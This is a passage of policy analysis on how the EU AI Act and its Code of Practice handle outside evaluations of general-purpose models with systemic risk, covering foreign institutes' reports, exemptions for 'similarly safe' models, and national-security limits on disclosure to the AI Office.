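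This is an ordinary form of mutual recognition. It does not apply to the evaluations that Article 55 requires of general-purpose models with systemic risk, for which the Act provides no certificate or official certifier. If, under a future agreement, a Canadian certifier approved a medical device built on a frontier model, the model's developer would still have to evaluate the model for risks such as cyber offence and report to the AI Office.

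Under the Code of Practice, developers of these models need not repeat the parts of a model's previous risk assessment that are still appropriate. They must include any available reports from the outside evaluators they used, as far as confidentiality allows. They may also skip outside evaluation if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. To qualify, the model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that add no material risk, and the developer must know of no other difference that would make it materially more dangerous. A new frontier model would rarely qualify, because developers usually release one to improve on the last.

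The Code also mentions the Network, under its old name. If the AI Office endorses the Network as a source, developers must take relevant information from it into account when they list the risks a model might pose. This would give foreign institutes' findings some influence under EU rules, but developers would still have to carry out their own evaluations.

A report by the British institute could therefore support a developer's case in Brussels. It might even count as the required outside evaluation if the testers were qualified and had enough time and access. Under the Code, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations. But the AI Office would not have to accept the institute's conclusion, and the developer would have to update its own report if new training, tools or computing power materially changed the model.

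Developers must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of that report unless national security laws that apply to them require otherwise. An American company might therefore have to leave out its results on the classified hacking benchmark. The AI Office would then have to rely on other evidence or use its powers under Article 92 to test the model itself.
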